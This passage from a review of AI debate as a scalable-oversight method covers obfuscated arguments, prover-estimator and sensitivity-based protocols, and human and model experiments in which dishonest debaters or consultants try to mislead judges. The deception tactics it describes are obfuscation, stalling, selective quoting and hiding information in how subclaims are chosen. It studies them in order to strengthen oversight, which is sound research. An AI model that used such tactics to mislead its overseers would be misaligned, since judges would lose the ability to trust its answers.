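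If the problem is general, it limits debate substantially. The original hope was that debaters could examine a small part of an enormous argument and give the judge reason to trust the rest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong.

### The default rule decides who wins

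The judge has to pick a winner even when nobody can point to a flaw. Barnes and colleagues counted an argument as correct if the other debater couldn't show a flaw in it. A cautious judge might instead distrust any long argument that nobody can check. Neither write-up covers how this affects the two sides, but a side-dependent verdict seems to follow directly. The table shows what happens when one debater builds a case too long to search for flaws and the other attacks it.

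| Default rule | The builder is right | The builder is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefuted arguments stand | Builder wins, correctly | Builder wins, incorrectly |
| Long arguments are suspect | Attacker wins, incorrectly | Attacker wins, correctly |

Under either rule, the verdict depends only on the debater's role, so it carries no information, like the verdict of a judge who accepts every answer. Training on such verdicts would not make the builder more honest.

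This is an inference from the definition, and nobody tested it in the OpenAI trials. The team did notice a related problem. A dishonest debater often chose how to break down the question, and the honest one did worse when limited to attacking that framework than when building a separate case. The team responded by having both debaters build an argument and attack the other's. That removes a fixed advantage for one role, but it doesn't settle a dispute over two arguments that nobody can refute. In the RSA example, the verdict under the trusting rule depends on whose argument the debaters happen to examine. The dishonest debater loses if they examine the honest proof, because no flaw can be found in it, and the honest debater loses if they examine the claims about factors.

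A swap test that reveals an advantage for the builder would not by itself show that obfuscation is the cause, because the advantage could also come from a trusting judge or from speaking first.

### When all-knowing debaters still mislead the judge

The judge's limits also cause difficulty. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game in which the debaters know everything but the judge hears only a limited number of arguments. The answer to a question depends on certain features of the world. The debaters take turns revealing features, N each, and cannot lie about them. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater's reward depends on how close its answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

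Debate favours truth-telling if the question depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. One more feature can be enough to ruin the debate. Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its features are present, each has a 50% chance of being present, and each debater may reveal five. If all ten are present, the honest debater reveals five of them while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the claim a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, although it is true. Kovařík and Carey call this kind of question unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

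They describe two other ways debate can fail. In an unstable debate, each new fact can reverse the conclusion, so a confident judge may swing from one answer to the other until time runs out. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that sound serious and take several turns to explain away.

Kovařík and Carey's analysis gives a reason to take swap tests seriously. A debater always does at least as well arguing second as arguing first, and the size of this advantage sets a lower bound on the worst-case error. Let δ be the difference between the judge's final beliefs under the two speaking orders, with both debaters playing optimally. Any answer between those two beliefs is then optimal, so in the worst case the winning answer is at least δ/2 away from the truth. If reversing the order changes the judge's belief from 30% to 70%, the error can be 20 percentage points or more. Kovařík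 and Carey conclude that a debate in which order matters a lot is probably far from promoting the truth.

Debate can fail even when speaking order doesn't affect the verdict. If the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, and each feature is as likely to be present as absent, a judge who is missing even one feature has only a 50% chance of being right. The debate is then useless, whoever speaks first. Order also doesn't matter when each feature is an independent piece of evidence, as in a list of pros and cons. The remaining error then depends on how much evidence each side had no time to present, and it can still be large if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones.

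### Writing out the whole argument

The complexity results mentioned earlier, such as the one for PSPACE, assume debaters who can find any flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under this assumption, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. One debater writes down the value of every gate and the other points to an error. With an obfuscated argument, the debater has the hard task of finding that error.

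*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the honest debater a realistic amount of computation. The honest debater's strategy takes polynomial time and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the number of questions put to human judges stays constant however long the argument is. A computer has checked the proof of one of the main theorems, which covers human judgements that vary at random.

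The drawback is that a debater must write out the full argument in steps that a person could in principle check. This removes the obfuscation, since an honest opponent can go through every step and report the false one, but it works only for arguments short enough to write down. To defend a large software change this way, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because nobody would have to do this.

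### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another remedy in 2025, in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely it is to be in each part of the argument. Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the first version's main theorem. This account follows the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

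The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it down into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
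3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He may say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A computer draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
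6. In the last round a person judges the current claim directly, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

Bob's probability for the current claim is p, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In each round, Alice scores (outcome − p) if she said "too low" and (p − outcome) if she said "too high". Bob's score is the negative of hers. The stakes rise each round, so catching Bob in a late round outweighs any earlier losses.

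Suppose a claim is true only if all 100 of its subclaims are true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He also says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing when they are compared. She picks a subclaim for a person to judge and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. She would have received the initial reward if she had admitted at the start that the claim was false, so obfuscation leaves her worse off on average even though Bob never finds the flaw.

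Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and Bob, who is lying, gives the same probabilities. Alice picks any subclaim, says that 99% is too low and gains 0.01 every time, only slightly more than the zero she would average with a false argument. Bob has denied a true conclusion while being wrong by only one percentage point about each subclaim.

The protocol therefore needs the argument to be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim turns out differently from the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if, whatever ε is and however the errors are combined,

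chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In the example with 100 subclaims, a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is at least 100.

Many empirical claims are sturdier. For example, if 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, the claim that a majority do is false only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. A dishonest Bob who spreads his doubt as thinly as possible still has to give each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong, so he loses 0.25 when the person judges a sound study, and ρ is 4.

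The theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can find a stable way to split the claim and knows the answers to all the subclaims, she can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With ρ = 4 and one split, that is 1/16. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that her answer is right, plus a small error term. This reply takes more computation than Alice's strategy, but the amount is bounded and Bob doesn't have to solve her hard subproblems. Alice therefore has a reason to be right as often as she can.

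Only the first promise depends on stability. If every argument that Alice can find for a true claim is delicate, she may lose, but she still can't gain by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such losses as errors on the side of safety. In effect, their default rule favors the attacker of a delicate argument, whichever side is right. The verdict on those arguments still depends on the role, but the direction of the bias is known in advance and gives Alice a reason to look for sturdier arguments.

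It isn't clear how many important questions have stable arguments. A mathematical proof is about as fragile as an argument can be, since one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use a proof-checking program for the mathematical parts and probabilities for less precise evidence. The guarantee is also practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. With ten subclaims, the factor is already about a billion. The examples with 90 studies or 100 subclaims illustrate stability, but they are too large for the guarantee to be practical.

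### A protocol that lets the critic object to delicate arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that one, until a person judges the last subclaim.

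If Alice is wrong that most of the 90 studies support her, she must have misdescribed at least 15 of the 60 she calls favourable. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random, knowing nothing about the studies, and have at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject an argument like that.

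For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, or ρ in prover-estimator debate. If 60 of 90 studies are favourable, a weight of 1/15 on each of the 60 is enough, and the sum is 4. If 50 of 99 are favourable, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and the sum is 50. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.

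Over d levels, his chance of following the error all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 90 subclaims, checking everything would require judging 729,000 claims.

Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the result holds on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honest play is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. That should make training easier, since neither side has to adapt to an opponent that is also changing.

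They then prove that no protocol can do much better for such arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. Finding the flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. With three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 questions when ρ = 4, and at least 900,000 for a delicate argument with ρ = 100. Under that assumption, this turns Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about robust arguments into a theorem. It also means that cleverer debate rules won't solve the problem for delicate arguments unless they use something more, such as known structure in how people judge.

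Methods without a second debater have a similar limit. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They construct proofs that let a single untrusted model convince a checker. One version works when the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so that spot checks are enough. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker would have to verify all of them. Chen and colleagues think that robustness is natural to ask for, since human answers contain mistakes anyway, and that one can often create it by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. Another version doesn't need robustness but assumes that the source of answers has a simple algebraic form, which suits a database better than a person.

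### From theorems to trained models

All these proofs treat the human judge's answer to the final, simple question as the truth. Some allow for random variation in the answers, but none shows that debate works when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem, along with debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims. If the judge prefers confident language on the last question, the debate can still reach the wrong verdict, even if the rules worked at every earlier step. The proofs also assume that the subclaims settle the main claim, or that someone can check whether they do. In the physics debates, much of the dishonest side's success came from breaking down the problem in misleading ways.

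A good strategy may also exist without a model learning it. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that Bob has a suitable strategy by describing a procedure that would produce it, but nobody can run that procedure because each step needs the true answers. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play the game. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. In each debate, the prover split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose where to continue. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the human's place at the end, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

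Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator trained in every round and was penalized by the squared difference between its probability and the larger models' verdict. The prover trained in every fifth round by reinforcement learning and was rewarded for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

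Guan and Hou's data support the narrow conclusion that the conditions of the theorem never held. The prover learned only every fifth round, so it got at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, and the models were too weak to split a question sensibly to begin with. Guan and Hou draw a broader conclusion, seeing a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach. The prover also hardly changed, so it can't have learned much of the behavior described in the abstract, where agents exploit weaknesses in the estimator.

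The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or measure whether the estimator could resist them. They propose to get the basic game working first, starting with reliable final checks and an estimator that has already learned to give accurate probabilities.

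## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

After OpenAI's physics debates, a group based mainly at New York University (NYU) ran three experiments with human debaters and judges to measure how often judges get the answer right. All three used questions from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. Debate did not improve the judges' accuracy in the first two experiments, but it did in the third.

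### One round of arguments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and defend assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

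The 194 judges, all online crowdworkers, could open the whole story for only 90 seconds. They judged from the story alone, from the story and quotations for both answers, or from the story, quotations and arguments. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised this to between 72% and 74%. Adding the arguments as well brought no further improvement, with accuracy between 68% and 72%.

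The judges slightly favored longer arguments. Ten extra words were associated with an increase of about 1.2 percentage points in an answer's share of the verdicts, and an extra quotation with an increase of 4.2 points. Correct and incorrect arguments didn't differ significantly in length, so this preference couldn't help the judges find the correct answer. But nobody varied the length on purpose, so the longer arguments may simply have been better.

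In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was at fault. The two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case.

### Adding a rebuttal

To test that explanation, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 after a pilot, and allowed them five minutes per verdict. The judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain. For comparison, they also judged questions with the quotations but no arguments.

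After reading both rounds of argument, the judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that it paid to answer only when a judge was at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Under those rules, the judges gave about 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments.

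Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result. Raters who had read the stories gave both sides' arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the opposing argument. The raters did notice that some questions asked for interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that a writer could make a decent case for either answer.

These results are disappointing for debate, but they don't show verdicts following the assigned side. When the judges gave an answer, they were right about four times out of five. They learned nothing useful from the arguments that they couldn't get from the quotations and a quick look at the story.

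### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge and let the debate run for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team and six belonged to the research team. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's and then replied in turn. Between rounds the judge could ask questions, request a particular quotation or explain what was still unclear.

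The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who instead says 90% scores about −0.15 if the favoured answer is right and −3.3 if it is wrong, so overstating confidence is heavily penalised. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer.

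The researchers also ran consultancies, and repeated both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. People judged every session.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters, limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

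Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate between people than with consultancy, and debate needed fewer rounds. Some questions were arguable or had a doubtful answer key, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have been only about 92.5% accurate.

The 10-point gap is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). Reliably detecting a gap of this size takes about 260 sessions of each kind, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. The team came up with consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, so the mix of people differed somewhat between the two formats. The result is encouraging, but it would be good to repeat it with more sessions.

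One question from the experiment shows how an opponent can help the judge. In a spy story called "The Cool War", a Russian agent named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans, and the judge has to decide why. The correct answer is that he wants the Cubans as scapegoats, and the tempting wrong answer is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the honest side quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge's probability for the correct answer went from 50% to 30%, then to 60% and then to 99%. In the consultancy, a dishonest consultant kept returning to Pashkov's line "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" and never mentioned where the invoice ended up. The judge asked for evidence on the other side, for the opening of the story and for its ending, but still chose the wrong answer after eleven turns. The example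 shows how a consultant can mislead a judge, but Michael and colleagues picked it because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

### When the consultant is lying

Judges in human consultancy found the correct answer 74% of the time on average, but only 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. If half of the sessions had an honest consultant, judges must have been right in about 88% of those.

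The consultant's answer was right half the time, so if verdicts depended only on the truth, the judges would have accepted it half the time. They accepted it 88% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong, which averages 64%. The extra 14 percentage points are the advantage an answer gained from having someone argue for it.

Still, a consultant's success depended more on whether their answer was correct than on which side they argued. Defending the correct answer raised a consultant's success rate by 48 percentage points, and judges were right more than half the time even when the consultant was lying. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, so a lying consultant who refused to produce evidence would have looked dishonest, and the evidence they did produce sometimes revealed the lie.

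Adding an opponent mainly reduced wins for the dishonest side. Dishonest debaters won 16% of debates, while dishonest consultants, who argued unopposed, won 40% of their sessions. Honest debaters won 84% of the time, slightly less than honest consultants, who won about 88%. Each consultancy figure comes from roughly 48 sessions, so either could easily be off by 10 points.

Each answer in a debate has a defender, but the verdict may still depend on debater skill or speaking order. Michael and colleagues assigned sides at random and did not report a swap test, so their results don't show how large these effects are.

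### Why judges got debates wrong

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of each wrong verdict, often several per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common problem in the failed debates, at 46%, was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In a quarter of the failed debates, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

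Style mattered less. Rhetoric persuaded the judge in 8% of the failed debates, and in 13% the judge read too much into superficial features of how the honest debater argued. All these percentages are based on only about 25 debates, so 8% is two debates.

Michael and colleagues find this list encouraging, because more careful judges and better debaters could avoid most of these mistakes. Their two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged. But the 46% can also be read as a worrying sign that the verdict depends on how well the honest side argues. Better debaters would make fewer of these mistakes when honest but would also lie better when dishonest, and Michael and colleagues agree that only further experiments can show which effect matters more.

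They didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. That isn't very reassuring about harder subjects, because a debater can often settle a dispute about a short story by quoting the right paragraph, but can't settle one about a long chain of physical reasoning that way.

### People compared with GPT-4

The sessions with GPT-4 gave the first evidence on whether judges do better as debaters become more skilled. Judges were more accurate with human experts than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, in which greater skill makes judges more accurate when there is an opponent and less accurate when there isn't.

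But this evidence is weak. With 87 GPT-4 debates and 154 human ones, a 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gain in debate runs from about −4 to +16 points. Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between either GPT-4 format and either human format.

Besides differing in persuasiveness, GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, and gave people 2.5. The judges may have done better with human debaters simply because those debaters showed them more of the story.

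GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest and 74% when it was honest, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, and its responses often revealed that it was lying. The higher accuracy in GPT-4 consultancy is therefore weak evidence of how judges would do with a model that lies well.

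### Limits of the positive result

Judges in this experiment had almost no opinion about the answer beforehand. People who already hold a false belief may be harder to correct, although *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates between models helped such people.

The debaters had read the story but weren't necessarily better at reasoning than the judge. The NYU group later tried to create a gap in skill by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments between language models about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in eight debates in each pilot, and in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine in the second. The team dropped the project because the dishonest models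 were too easy to catch, and did not count the result against debate. One model defended a wrong output by appealing to the function's "abstract" logic, and another sometimes refused to lie or switched sides. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that the positive human result covers only one kind of task.

On some questions, both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in a stalemate. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would then report low confidence instead of picking a winner. Their own judges were somewhat overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. There may also be a strong dishonest strategy that none of these debaters thought of.

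### Why the third experiment came out differently

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why their experiment succeeded where the earlier ones failed. Their judges couldn't skim the story, the debaters always had to expect another reply, and the judges could ask questions.

Open-ended length is probably not essential. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, and their human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Hiding the story looks like the more important change, since a judge who can skim the text has less reason to pay attention to the debaters. But none of the three NYU experiments compared the same debates with the story hidden and with it available, and the debaters, judges and question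 selection also changed.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant, without a condition in which judges saw only quotations. Both results could therefore be right if debate helps mainly because each side picks out evidence the other would leave out, while the arguments around that evidence contribute little. The amount quoted can't explain the gain, because consultants quoted more than debaters did, but the choice of quotations might. Researchers could test this by hiding the story from judges and showing some a full debate and others only its quotations.

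## Experiments with model debaters of different strength

The comparison between people and GPT-4 did not settle whether judges do better as debaters get stronger. Language models allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can strengthen the debaters while keeping the questions and the judge the same. The experimenter can swap in a more capable model, or let the same model draft several arguments and use the best one. Nobody trained the debaters during these experiments. If the honesty premise holds, judge accuracy should rise as the debaters get stronger.

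### Twenty debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on QuALITY questions whose stories the judge couldn't see. They made 20 debaters out of four language models. Some used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of an argument and a second model keeps the most persuasive one. Others also revised their drafts using another model's critiques. The model that picked the arguments couldn't see the story either, so it favored arguments that would persuade a judge who hadn't read it.

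Khan and colleagues gave each debater an Elo rating based on four matches on a set of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They then had every debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and measured how often the judge was right. Accuracy rose strongly with the debaters' ratings. The truth advantage grew too, so the more persuasive debaters had improved more at defending correct answers than at defending incorrect ones. Stronger debaters also raised accuracy when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. This check is important because GPT-4-Turbo had also picked the arguments, which might have made the debaters more persuasive only to that model.

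With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 sampling on both sides, the accuracy figures were:

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Without the story or any help | 48% | 60% |
| After consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| After debate | 76% | 88% |
| With the full story | 92.5% | 89% |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The 89% for people comes from the original QuALITY readers and is probably too low for these questions, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

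The human trial collected 953 verdicts from 21 judges, who remained from an initial 30 after training and a selection test. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The judges were underconfident, unlike those in the NYU experiment. Accuracy was 94% on verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions. The main human trial used only the strongest debaters, so its 88% accuracy is good evidence that people can judge debates between models but doesn't show how their accuracy changes with debater strength.

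In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for wrong ones. Part of the decline is arithmetic, because consultants argue for the correct answer in only half their sessions. If a consultant wins 80% of its sessions, the judge's accuracy can be at most 70%, and if it always wins, accuracy is exactly 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one debater's win is the other's loss.

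### Why the quotations matter

In this task, a stronger debater may largely be one that is better at finding evidence. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common problem was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it chose quotations badly. A more capable model can fix that by searching the story better. A more capable dishonest debater also searches better, but the story presumably contains less evidence for its answer.

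The judge can also tell real evidence from invention, because software marks genuine quotations and the judge is told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues expect debate to need something like this. Without it, a debater could make up a plot in which its answer is right, and a judge who can't see the story would never find out. For other subjects, they suggest using simulators or experimental data instead. They add that a larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question, may be much harder to debate than one short story.

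So the rising slope supports the honesty premise mainly for disputes that a quotation can settle.

### Nine tasks and a smaller slope

Kenton and colleagues extended the test in 2024 to nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the subjects included school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The ninth used questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

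Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned-side consultancy across the tasks. Debate compared much less favorably with judges working alone. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but every judge was more accurate when it could read the article itself. When nothing was hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate than they were alone.

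To measure how judge accuracy changes with debater strength, Kenton and colleagues used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling. They wrote opening statements against each other in 512 debates, about 57 per task. All five had a truth advantage. On tasks that hid an article from the judge, accuracy rose somewhat with debater strength. On the other tasks, neither accuracy nor the truth advantage showed a clear trend. Best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly raising accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this "a mildly negative sign" because best-of-N is a low-compute stand-in for training.

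The design made a steep slope unlikely, though. The main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater it judged, so it could learn little about a mathematics problem from a debater like Gemma 7B. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave broadly similar results as a judge, but it too was stronger than some of the debaters. The ratings may also be slightly off. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges prefer text from their own model family. If they are right, the ratings partly reflect whether the debater and judge come from the same family.

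### When debaters choose their own side

A debater assigned a side often has to defend an answer it would not have given. Kenton and colleagues therefore also selected the debates in which one debater, the protagonist, defended the answer the same model gives when asked directly, while its opponent had to defend the other answer. They called this open debate and compared it with open consultancy.

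In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer as by one that had chosen the right answer. A reward based on those verdicts would give the model almost no incentive to choose correctly. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this benefit. Open debate at best matched open consultancy, and it did worse on the tasks with hidden articles. This is because the model usually chose the right answer. On the tasks with nothing hidden, it did so 84% of the time, about five times as often as it chose a wrong one, so each point of accuracy lost on the right choices cancelled about five points gained on the wrong ones. That tradeoff is bad for someone who needs a single verdict, but it may be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer reinforces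 it.

### Rating the judges as well

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models and rated the judges as well as the debaters. In their version of the game, the judge wins by picking the correct answer, and the debaters share a single rating as the judge's opponent. They measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

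On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. The patterns were similar on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a logic test. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, judges' and debaters' ratings were both mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues find the debaters' flat rating promising, because more capable debaters did not fool the judges more often. But it also means that judges were about as accurate with strong debaters as with weak ones. Khan and colleagues, who also used QuALITY, had found a better result, with strong debaters making the judge more accurate. The disagreement isn't easy to explain. Engels and colleagues varied the model without adding best-of-N sampling, but in Khan and colleagues' experiment the choice of model had affected persuasiveness more than the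 sampling did.

They also estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points ahead of the overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's replies about 91% of the time. In the scheme they studied, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and every step has to work. With the best number of steps, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 9% to 14% for three other oversight games. Debate's rate is still close to having no oversight, because debate would succeed half the time even if the judge flipped a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

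### Which pairs of models gained

Results with more recent models are more encouraging, with some qualifications. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong proposer solved a problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge, who saw the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on competition-style mathematics.

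The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the proposer's solution, when the proposer also defended it (open consultancy), and after a full debate. The last column compares debate with the solution alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
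| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
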